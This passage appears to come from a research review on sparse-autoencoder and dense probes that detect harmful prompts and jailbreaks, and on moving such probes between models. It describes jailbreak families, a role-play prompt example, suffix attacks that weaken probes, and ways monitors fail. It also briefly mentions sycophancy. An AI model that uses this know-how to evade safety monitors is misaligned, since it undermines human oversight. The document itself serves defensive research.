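In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by using three models from one generation: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and the chat version of the 9B model. All of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which uses the same training settings throughout. For each model, they tested three layers (early, middle and late) and two SAE widths. The tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language.

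Gallifant and colleagues' sparse classifiers had F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat both a word-counting classifier and a dense probe. The 9B models averaged above 0.85, consistently higher than the 2B model, and middle layers usually did slightly better than early or late ones. This is reasonable evidence that sparse probes improve with size in this family. It doesn't show whether the sparse probes' advantage over dense ones changes with size, because the dense baseline is averaged across all three models.

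The dense baseline was also at a disadvantage. It read only the last token, whereas the sparse classifiers added up each feature's activation over the whole text:

F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

where fₜ is the vector of SAE features at token t. In the preferred version, each entry of F then becomes 1 if it is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The 113-task comparison showed how much reading more tokens can favour sparse probes.

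Adding up a feature's activations across tokens can also let the classifier use prompt length as a shortcut. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on every token totals 0.9 in a three-token prompt, which is below the cut-off, and 1.2 in a four-token prompt, which is above it. If harmful prompts in a dataset tend to be longer, the classifier can use length to detect them. The main tests wouldn't expose this because they used cross-validation, which draws the training and test prompts from the same data.

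Gallifant and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers trained on English did moderately worse in other languages than classifiers trained in those languages. They also used features from smaller models to predict whether larger models would answer correctly, and reported transfer from the 2B model to the 9B chat model. Predicting correct answers is a different task from detecting harm, so this result is weak evidence about harm probes.

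### Do the selected features concern harm?

Even if sparse probes did equally well on two models, they might rely on different aspects of a prompt. Fomin gives an example from Llama 8B, in which a prompt asks the model to play an AI called ARIA and explain how to make "energetic materials". The probe correctly flags the prompt, but largely because of how the request is presented. The biggest contribution, 15.9, comes from a feature labelled as toxic role-play. A feature labelled as non-English or encoded text contributes 10.8, although the prompt is in plain English, and the feature for chemicals and explosives contributes only 3.2.

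The clearest evidence on this question comes from research that uses SAE features to stop jailbreaks rather than detect them. Assogba and colleagues tested a method called CC-Delta on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It works as follows:

1. Average each SAE feature over the tokens of a plain harmful request.
2. Average it over the same tokens when the request is inside a jailbreak template.
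3. Subtract the second average from the first, and repeat this for 2,020 pairs of prompts.
4. Keep the features that change consistently in one direction, and rank them by the size of their typical change relative to its spread.
5. While the model answers a new prompt, add the average change for the top features to its activations.

The last step pushes the activations back towards what they would have been without the template. Assogba and colleagues compared this with pushing along the average difference in the full activations, testing both methods against twelve fixed attacks and the automated rewriting attack PAIR. The sparse method gave a better balance between safety and usefulness on all four models, including on attacks that they hadn't used to choose its features. Its advantage was largest on Llama 8B, the model on which Rahman's sparse probe did no better than guessing.

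So SAE features can be better for changing a model's behaviour even where they seem worse for detecting harm, because the two tasks place different demands on them. Assogba and colleagues show that, once the features and the strength are fixed, their method amounts to adding one vector to the activation at each token, as the dense method does. The SAE's only role is to help choose that vector.

The selection method also does not favour features that detect harm. Both prompts in each pair contain the same harmful request, so a feature that responded equally to the harm in both would show no difference and would not be selected. The selected features respond to whether the template is present.

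Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, examined what such features respond to. Nonlocality measures how widely the tokens that influence a feature are spread through the text. For each token t, they calculated how strongly a small change to that token's input vector xₜ would affect the feature's activation z:

influence(t) = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖²

They then divided each influence by the total, to get shares p(t) that add up to 1, and took the entropy:

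nonlocality = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Nonlocality is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name Robert has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits.

Lin and colleagues repeated the CC-Delta selection and found that 21 of the 25 chosen features had zero nonlocality. These features were active almost only on the first token of the plain request. They switch off when a template precedes the request, because the same words then come later in the text. Comparing the two versions to find differences will therefore pick out features that mark the start of the text.

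They then steered the model with each group of features separately and measured how often it resisted a held-out attack called Few-Shot JSON. For comparison, they also pushed the activations in random directions.

| Features used for steering | Length of the added vector | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| The 21 positional features | 2.04 | 91.1% |
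| The other 4 | 2.40 | 50.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

The improvement came entirely from the positional features, not from the four features that respond to content. As a control, a push in a random direction, equal in length to the push from all 25 features, gave about 70% as much improvement, perhaps because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts a harmful answer. The positional features helped much more than a random push of the same length, so they had a real effect, but recognising harm doesn't explain it.

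This analysis covers only one attack and one model. Lin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and describe it as the model from the original study, but Assogba and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The features chosen for the Gemma and Qwen models may differ. It is also unclear how the positional features help against attacks that rewrite the whole request.

The evidence about refusal is broader. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* looked in five models from three families for features that refusal depends on and that jailbreaks suppress. It used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a module's output instead of reconstructing its input. Intervening on most of the candidate features affected refusal, but restoring any single one rarely made the model refuse again. Assogba and colleagues likewise often needed tens or hundreds of features to stop jailbreaks.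 This need for many features is the most consistent finding across models so far, but it concerns refusal and steering and may not apply to harm detection.

### What else differs between the studies

The model is only one of many things that change from study to study. The table lists some of the others.

| | Fomin (Llama 8B) | Gallifant and colleagues | Assogba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
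| Features in the SAE | 131,000 | 16,000 to 131,000 | 65,000 or 131,000 |
| Features active per token | About 47 | About 100 | 73 on Gemma 2B, 153 on Gemma 9B |
| Layer | 27 | Early, middle and late | 14 to 20 |
| Tests | Unseen datasets | Familiar datasets | Familiar and unseen attacks |
| Main measure | AUROC and accuracy | F1 | Safety and usefulness of answers |

Results from the same model can depend heavily on how sparse the SAE is. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted an SAE into each of six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so that later layers received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The median success rate of GCG suffix attacks fell from 55% to 19%, even when the attacker could optimise against the SAE. On Gemma 2 9B, they also varied sparsity while keeping the layer and the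 number of features the same. Suffixes found on models without an SAE succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active per token and 21.2% when about 310 were. This study measured attacks rather than probes.

The SAE's training data can matter too. Assogba and colleagues tested chat versions of both Gemma models, but their SAE for the 2B model came from the base version and their SAE for the 9B model from the chat version. Any difference between the two models' results could therefore also come from how the SAEs were trained. Smith and colleagues improved their sparse probes by fine-tuning the SAE on chat data, without changing the model.

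*ProbeSAE*, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, adds a classification objective to the usual SAE training to bring sparse probes closer to dense ones on tasks such as detecting toxic text. It also includes matching SAEs fine-tuned on the same data without that objective, so researchers can separate the objective's effect from the effect of extra training.

The choice of token can change both a sparse probe's score and the features it relies on. When Fomin moved the sparse probe on Llama 8B from the end of the user's message to the end of the whole prompt, its average AUROC on datasets with both labels rose from 0.867 to 0.904. The share of shortcuts among its top features also rose, from 30% to 46%.

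Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the SAE requires several SAEs for each model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two types of SAE for every model, with five training runs of each type. Its sparse probes classify news topics, sentiment and emotions, so the same comparison has yet to be made for harm.

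## Can a probe or a feature found in one model be used in another?

Researchers can often move a harm-detection probe to another model without new labels and lose little AUROC. This works best when the label depends only on the prompt, and the moved probe usually needs a new threshold. There is little evidence on how well moved probes work on jailbreaks, and researchers who match sparse features between models don't seem to have tested this.

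### Three meanings of "generalises across models"

The claim that a finding generalises across models can mean any of the following:

- The recipe repeats: researchers train a new probe on each model with the same data and method, and every probe works.
- The concept matches: a direction or feature in one model responds to the same inputs as one in the other.
- The probe moves: weights trained on one model also work on the other, after a conversion if necessary, but without retraining on labelled examples.

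Most comparisons between models test only whether the same method works on each model, not whether a probe or feature from one works in another. For example, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to recognise social media posts about self-harm. On the easier of two datasets, all four probes had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97. The best layer was always the last or second-to-last.

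Gemma-3 4B's probe had an AUROC of 0.969, close to the best. But the average self-harm post and the average control post were only 1.18 standard deviations apart along the line joining them, compared with just over 2 in the other three models. The signal in Gemma may therefore be spread over more directions, even though the same method works.

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find a safety direction in each of nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Strengthening each model's direction in its weights made all nine refuse more harmful requests. They didn't try one model's direction in another.

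The same method for training a probe can work on two models even if the resulting probes detect different concepts. One model's probe could detect dangerous topics while the other's detects commands, and both would do well on a test in which the harmful prompts are dangerous commands.

Even when two models represent the same concept, a probe from one may fail in the other, because they can store the same information in different coordinates. The probe from the first section has weights (2, −1, 0) and constant −2.5. It gives the average harmful activation, (3, 1, 1), a score of 2.5 and the average harmless one, (1, 2, 1), a score of −2.5. Suppose a second model computes the same three numbers but stores the first two in the opposite order. Its averages are then (1, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1), which the same probe scores at −3.5 and 0.5, so it misses the harmful average and flags the harmless one.

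Something similar happens with real models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, swapped probes between Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. The swapped probes did no better than chance, but probes transferred well after the researchers converted both models' activations to a common form.

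### How to move a probe

Moving a probe takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled sentences and record their activations.
2. Fit a map that turns the first model's activations into the second's.
3. Apply the map to the probe's weights.
4. Choose a new threshold using harmless prompts run through the second model.

One way to fit the map is to solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

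minimise Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖² subject to RᵀR = I

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average over all the sentences. The constraint allows the matrix R to rotate or reflect activations but not stretch or shrink them. The new probe's weights are R times the old probe's weights.

In the three-entry example, R swaps the first two entries, so the weights become (−1, 2, 0). With these weights, the second model's harmful average scores −1 + 6 − 2.5 = 2.5 and its harmless average scores −2 + 2 − 2.5 = −2.5, the same as in the first model.

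Theory gives some reason to expect a simple map between two models' activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proved that, under standard assumptions, if two models produce identical output scores for every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. But real models don't produce identical outputs, and many probes read earlier layers, so only experiments can show how well a map works in practice.

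The two models may also have different numbers of layers, so researchers must choose which layers to pair. A common choice is to pair layers at the same relative depth, such as 60% of the way through each model. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead learned the correspondence for 42 pairs of models and found that each layer of one model drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other. They used their maps to transfer a probe for hallucinations, not harm.

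### How much of the signal survives

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran the most detailed test of this method. They took six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families and moved probes from each model to each of the others, for 30 pairs in total. They fitted each map on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, so the fitting used no examples of the tasks.

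They report the share of above-chance AUROC that a probe keeps:

share kept = (moved AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

A native probe is trained directly on the second model. The table gives typical results for difference-of-means probes on the first 12 pairs, which cover four of the models. The shares are medians over pairs, so they don't follow exactly from the other two columns.

| Task | Native AUROC | Moved AUROC | Share kept |
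|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Harmful and alarming but harmless requests (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

Probes moved from one model to another kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on tasks about the prompt itself, but less on tasks about whether an answer was true. The other 18 pairs gave similar results.

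Alpman and Altun also tested logistic regression on the harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench. Despite the benchmark's name, these requests have no jailbreak applied to them. The native probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the moved probe 0.949, so the moved probe kept about 92% of the native probe's margin above chance. A classifier using only the words scored 0.76, so the moved probe detected more than vocabulary.

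A probe moved to another model still needs a well-chosen threshold. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, the moved probe flagged 31% of harmless XSTest prompts. A native probe flagged 27%, so most of the increase came from the change of data rather than the change of model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless XSTest prompts instead, the moved probe caught 81% of the harmful ones and a native probe caught 86%.

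The moved probe was clearly weaker under attack. An attacker who could query it 20 times while searching for a suffix reduced its AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.95, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 50%, compared with 83% for a native probe. Combining moved probes from four layers raised recall to 64%.

Moving a probe may also save less work than it seems to. On XSTest, a moved probe did about as well as a native probe trained on four or fewer labelled prompts, while on the maths task it matched one trained on 57. Labels about the prompt stay valid when the model changes, so anyone who still has the training prompts can run them through the new model and train a new probe. Alpman and Altun recommend doing this whenever possible. Moving a probe is mainly useful when the original data are private, deleted or held by another company.

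### Why a closer-fitting map can be worse

Alpman and Altun found that probes transferred less well with maps that predicted the second model's activations more accurately. Ridge regression and small neural networks can stretch and shrink activations, so they matched the 600 sentences more closely than the Procrustes map did. Probes moved with these maps had a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 across the four tasks, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes.

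This happens because a flexible map concentrates on directions along which ordinary sentences vary a lot. It shrinks the others, since errors in them add little to the total error, but a probe may depend on them. In SQuAD sentences, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97% of the variation, yet about 40% of the maths probe's squared weight lay outside that quarter.

For example, suppose two models have identical activations with two entries, and the entries' variances over ordinary sentences are 100 and 1. A ridge regression map from one model to the other multiplies each entry by variance / (variance + penalty). With a penalty of 6, the first entry keeps 94% of its size and the second only 14%. Suppose a probe flags prompts when the first entry plus ten times the second is above zero. A harmful prompt with activation (−5, 1) scores 5. After the ridge map, its activation is about (−4.7,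 0.14) and it scores about −3.3, so the probe misses it. A Procrustes map would leave the activation unchanged.

The Procrustes map still transferred probes between models best with 20,000 sentences instead of 600, but its AUROC rose only from 0.882 to 0.891. Using a mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages made a bigger difference on one unfamiliar set of prompt injections, raising AUROC by about 0.10.

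Low-variance directions also help explain why difference-of-means probes usually moved better than logistic regression. Alpman and Altun found that these directions match poorly between models, and logistic regression can give them large weights. On XSTest, the moved difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.911 for logistic regression. The best native probe may not be the best one to move. On TruthfulQA, a probe that made some use of low-variance directions had a higher native AUROC than the plain difference of means (0.932 vs. 0.873) but a lower one after the move (0.813 vs. 0.824).

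### Labels that depend on the model

Probes transfer badly between models when the label describes what a particular model does. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with a biased user. Their logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on the model it was trained on, but this fell to 0.62 when the probe was used on another model.

Part of the problem was that the two models complied with different prompts. On a shared subset, their labels had a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A probe that perfectly predicted the first model's behaviour would therefore often be wrong about the second. On that subset, label disagreement explained nearly all of the loss for difference-of-means probes. Over all 300 test prompts, it explained only 31%, so the map also lost part of the signal.

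The same problem should affect probes that predict jailbreak success, because a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another.

Bakker and Louizos's results fit this pattern. They replaced each activation with its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed texts. Each angle then refers to the same text in every model, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another without fitting a map between them. Their safety probes predicted whether a separate model, Llama Guard, would judge the monitored model's answer unsafe, so the labels depended on the monitored model's behaviour. With six models, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another.

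Results were much worse on some models from other families. On GPT-OSS 20B, the transferred safety probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.67, although the first figure is unreliable because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers on that dataset. A transferred probe for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785, so the model contained the information, but the transferred probe couldn't detect it.

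Procrustes did better than the angle method when Alpman and Altun compared them on labels about the prompt. At a 5% false-positive rate on XSTest, difference-of-means probes detected 81% of harmful prompts with Procrustes and 41% with the angle method.

### Moving a jailbreak detector

Lee and Kondor tested moving probes from one model to another, for jailbreak detection as well as harm detection. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5 7B and moved them using unlabelled text. As a control, they also moved the probes to a model with random weights.

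| Probe | Native, Qwen2.5 7B | Moved to Qwen2.5 3B | Moved to Qwen2.5 14B | Moved to Mistral 7B | Moved to random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The jailbreaking probe worked well on other sizes of Qwen but lost most of its above-chance AUROC on Mistral, while the toxicity and harmful-content probes lost little. A harm probe's success on another model is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak detector will also work there.

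The random-weights control shows that part of a moved probe's score can come from the text alone, because even an untrained network's activations depend on the words in the prompt. For harmful content, the control scored almost half as far above chance as the probe moved to Mistral.

Lee and Kondor also tried to predict when a probe would transfer poorly. Their map covers only the directions that their set of probes use, so they can check how much of a new probe's direction lies outside that set. This safeguard can be too cautious. For a privacy probe outside the set, their map gave an AUROC of 0.68 on Mistral, while a map of the whole activation gave 0.93.

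### From a base model to its successors

A map may be unnecessary when developers make the new model by further training the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested harm probes from four base models on chat and reasoning models derived from them, without changing the probes' weights. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest rose or fell by no more than 0.027.

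On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, in every case more than simple geometry predicts from the measured angles. If each class were an equally wide, round cloud and rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation, or 87% for 30 degrees. One explanation for the smaller loss is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The angle was also a poor guide to which probes would lose accuracy.

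Although the probes' AUROC was stable, their false positive rate rose on another dataset. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model can often also be used on its chat version, according to the research summarised in that study. On Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved almost as much of the chat model's ability to predict text as one trained on the chat model itself. But on the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

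### Matching features by correlation

When two models have separate SAEs, researchers can look for pairs of features that are active on the same text. *Towards Universality* (2024) did this for Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. It recorded every feature's activation on a million tokens and computed, for each Pythia feature i,

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(uᵢ, vⱼ)

where uᵢ is the list of that feature's activations and vⱼ is the corresponding list for Mamba feature j. The Pearson correlation, corr, is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

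Every feature has a best match by this definition, even if the match is poor, so only a high correlation is evidence of a shared concept. Some correlation will also arise by chance, because each feature has about 590,000 candidates across Mamba's 24 SAEs. The method is easiest to apply when both models split text into the same tokens. Earlier studies paired only a minority of features.

Researchers can also transfer the SAE itself. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a linear map with an added constant to transfer an SAE's weights from a smaller model to a larger one. Training the larger model's SAE from these weights took up to 50% less compute. But features for meaning and features for text structure transferred noticeably differently, so an SAE's harm features may not transfer well even if the SAE as a whole does.

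### Training one SAE for several models

Another option is to train features that are shared across models from the start. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of features for four base models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as feature 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all four.

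The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate SAEs did. Its features also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features from separate SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards. Some of this agreement comes from training, which rewards features that let one model's activations reconstruct another's. Even so, when 128 features were selected separately for each model on each piece of text, an average of 59 were the same across all four models.

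Features with similar meanings in different models didn't always play similar roles. Ognev and colleagues scored how features related to each model's inputs and outputs, and the scores correlated only moderately between models, at 0.52 and 0.48. Two models can therefore activate the same feature on the same text but use it differently.

Developers can add a new model later by training only its encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues did this for a Llama chat model and reconstructed its activations as well as the model's own SAE did. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly converts several models' activations to a common space and trains one SAE there. For each of 590 features, it compared the lists of inputs that most strongly activated the feature in different models. The median overlap (shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list) was 0.569. At that overlap, two lists of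 100 inputs would share about 73.

A crosscoder is also a shared sparse dictionary, and researchers often use one to find differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and another on GPT-OSS 20B and a DeepSeek reasoning model. Each crosscoder used 100 million pairs of activations from an equal mix of web text and real chats.

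None of this work on sparse features seems to have tested whether a matched or shared harm feature stays active in both models under a jailbreak. High correlation on ordinary text doesn't show that it does. Suppose a harm feature is active on the same 100 of 10,000 ordinary tokens in two models, always with a value of 1. It is also active on ten additional tokens from jailbreaks in the first model, but inactive on all ten in the second. The correlation over all 10,010 tokens is still 0.95.

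## What models, attacks and controls would a test across models need?

To test whether sparse harm features generalise beyond one model, researchers would need models of several sizes from each of several families, SAEs trained with one recipe, and probes whose training data excludes whole families of jailbreaks. Existing comparisons of sparse and dense harm probes each lack at least one of these. With nine models, the main comparison takes 540 probe fits. These take little compute, but researchers would have to train the SAEs first.

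### Three hypotheses

The claim that sparse harm representations generalise combines three hypotheses:

1. Sparse probes match dense probes on held-out attacks. On every model, the dense probe leads by no more than a small margin chosen before the test.
2. The gap doesn't depend on model size. Within each family, the dense probe's lead is about the same on small and large models.
3. Matched features carry the signal in each model. Features chosen in one model have counterparts in the others, and a probe that reads only those counterparts still detects harm in held-out attacks.

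Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, if the dense probe leads by 0.08 AUROC on every model, sparse probes don't match dense ones, but the gap doesn't depend on model size. Sparse probes could also match dense ones on every model while relying on unrelated features in each.

The hypothesis about matched features needs its own procedure:

1. Select the most useful features in a reference model, such as Gemma 3 12B, using the probe's training data.
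2. Run all the models on the same ordinary sentences and record each feature's highest value in each sentence. Comparing whole sentences avoids the problem that model families split text into different tokens.
3. For each selected feature, find the feature in the second model whose values correlate with it most strongly.
4. Train a probe on the second model using only these counterparts.
5. Test it on held-out attacks, next to a probe that reads the same number of random features that are active about as often.

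The random features matter because a large enough set of arbitrary features can detect harm fairly well. Suppose probes have an AUROC of 0.85 on matched features, 0.88 on the second model's own best features and 0.83 on random features. The matched features come close to the best ones, but matching has improved AUROC by only 0.02 over random selection.

### Which models?

Three sizes from each of three families would separate the effect of size from the effect of family. One possible set is:

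| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 9B | 27B |
| Ministral-3 | 3B | 8B | 14B |

Each row has models of different sizes from one family, and each column compares families at similar sizes. The sizes in a column don't match exactly, so the analysis should use each model's actual parameter count. The Ministral models span less than a fivefold range in size, so a trend within that family is harder to measure.

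All nine should be chat models, because a base model has no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. None should be a mixture-of-experts model, because the size of such a model is ambiguous. Wu and Wei also varied size and family together, but they used base models and no SAEs. Their results from pairs of neighbouring sizes were unstable, which is a good reason to use at least three sizes per family.

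### Which SAEs already exist?

Of the best-known public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), only Gemma Scope 2 covers a wide range of model sizes consistently. McDougall and colleagues trained its SAEs for all five Gemma 3 sizes with the same learning rate and batch size, then fine-tuned a version of each SAE for the corresponding chat model.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models, but its SAEs for Qwen3.5 27B come from the chat version and those for the other Qwen3.5 models from base versions. A difference between 9B and 27B could therefore reflect chat training rather than size. For the Qwen3 chat models, He and colleagues trained SAEs at three sizes but covered only the first nine of the largest model's 36 layers.

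Llama offers fewer options for comparing model sizes. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs, all trained on one 8B base model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two sizes, but from different Llama releases.

| Collection | Models | Problem for a test across models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Only one family |
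| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 at 1.7B and 8B, Qwen3.5 at 2B, 9B and 27B, and two mixture-of-experts models | Mixes base and chat models |
| Qwen3 chat SAEs from He and colleagues | Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Only early layers at 8B |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Only one size |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Two sizes from different releases |

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, lists other SAEs, including some for OLMo-3 7B and 32B. Different people made the 7B and 32B SAEs, so comparing them would mix the effect of model size with differences in SAE training.

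### When to train new SAEs

Public SAEs are good enough for studying model size within Gemma 3. Comparing families requires new SAEs for all nine models, including the Gemma ones. Google trained its SAEs on text like Gemma's pretraining data, and the Qwen Team used in-house data, so outsiders can't train SAEs for another family on either dataset.

A recipe for training an SAE has to specify the text, the number of tokens, the SAE's type, width and sparsity, and the training settings. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives a complete example for Qwen3 8B, with 500 million tokens of public web text in batches of 2,048, 65,536 features, and an average of 80 active features per token. For chat models, the text should also include conversations with the monitored model's own replies, since fine-tuning on chat data improved the sparse probes that Smith and colleagues tested.

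Identical settings can still produce SAEs of different quality. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so the same learning rate may not suit every model. McDougall and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the activations to a standard average size before training.

Researchers should also measure sparsity and reconstruction error themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested four public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs left between 12% and 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained. One was labeled as having 107 active features per token but had 118 on the test text.

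An SAE can have a low reconstruction error without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Similar reconstruction errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for comparing sparse probes between two models.

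### What to fix before testing

Small design choices can change a probe's results a great deal. In Fomin's tests on Llama-3.1 8B, a dense probe at layer 27 correctly classified 60% of one set of prompt injections, while one at layer 25 correctly classified 14%. A choice that helps on one model may hurt on another. When Doda widened a last-token probe, the share of jailbreaks it caught rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

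Fomin chose the layer and token position for each model by average accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the test data influenced the probes. In a comparison of sparse and dense probes, this would probably favour the sparse ones, because they have more settings to try. Fixing the settings by rule avoids the problem:

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer | Halfway through each model |
| Token | The marker that ends the user's turn |
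| SAE width | 16 times the length of the activation |
| SAE sparsity | About 100 active features per token |
| Features in the sparse probe | 128 |

The halfway layers are 17, 24 and 31 in the three Gemma models and 12, 16 and 32 in the Qwen models. Smith and colleagues also found that the best layer in Gemma 2 9B was about halfway through. Gemma Scope 2 offers its widest choice of SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, so researchers could repeat the Gemma tests at the other three depths and report the results from all four.

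The marker that ends the user's turn comes after the whole message and is the same token in every prompt to a given model. Smith and colleagues found that probing this token worked about as well as taking each feature's highest value over all tokens, which was generally their best method. Sparse and dense probes must use the same token, or the comparison will partly measure the benefit of using more text.

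The exact width of the SAE probably matters less. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made relatively little difference to sparse probes, which did better when the SAE had more active features per token and when the probe used more features.

Using the same number of features for every model could still make model size appear to affect the results when it doesn't. Under the rule above, the three Qwen3.5 models get SAEs with about 33,000, 66,000 and 82,000 features, so 128 features are 0.39%, 0.20% and 0.16% of the total. A wider SAE may split one broad harm feature into several narrow ones, so 128 features could cover fewer kinds of harm in the largest model. Repeating the test with 16 features and again with all of them would show whether the trend depends on the number of features used.

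Some settings still need tuning for both kinds of probe, such as how strongly the logistic regression penalises large weights. Researchers can tune them using one of the training attacks, held out as a validation set. They should also reselect the 128 features for each split, using only that split's training data.

### Splitting the attacks and datasets

The attack families can be the six kinds of jailbreak listed in the first section: role-play templates, added suffixes, rewrites, encodings, multi-turn attacks and translation. The probe trains on five families and is tested on the sixth, until each has been held out once. This is stricter than the test by Smith and colleagues, which had persona templates in both training and testing.

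Every prompt needs its own attack label, because a dataset's name may not describe everything in it. When Fomin held out two jailbreak datasets together, accuracy on them was only one point lower than when each was held out alone. This small drop may be misleading, because at least two of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in the training data. A prompt that combines two attacks, such as an encoded request inside a role-play story, should stay out of training whenever either attack is held out.

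Whole datasets need to be held out too, as in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Researchers could divide the sources of harmful requests into six groups and remove one group along with each attack family. Each probe then has four test sets:

| | New requests from familiar datasets | Requests from held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | Ordinary test | Effect of new data |
| Held-out attack | Effect of a new attack | Both effects together |

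The bottom-right cell gives the main result, and the others help explain it. If a probe does badly only when both the attack and the dataset are new, tests that change only one of them won't show the failure.

The test should pair each attack family with a different dataset group from run to run. The first run could pair attack 1 with group 1, attack 2 with group 2, and so on. Each later run would shift every attack to the next group, so in the second run attack 1 is paired with group 2 and attack 6 with group 1. Five runs would pair every attack with five of the six groups, without any extra fits.

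Researchers should remove near-duplicate prompts before splitting the data into training and test sets. Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Researchers should compare the requests before adding any jailbreak, because a long template can make two different requests look alike. They should then compare the templates separately, so that slightly edited copies of one template don't end up in both sets.

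### Harmful and harmless twins

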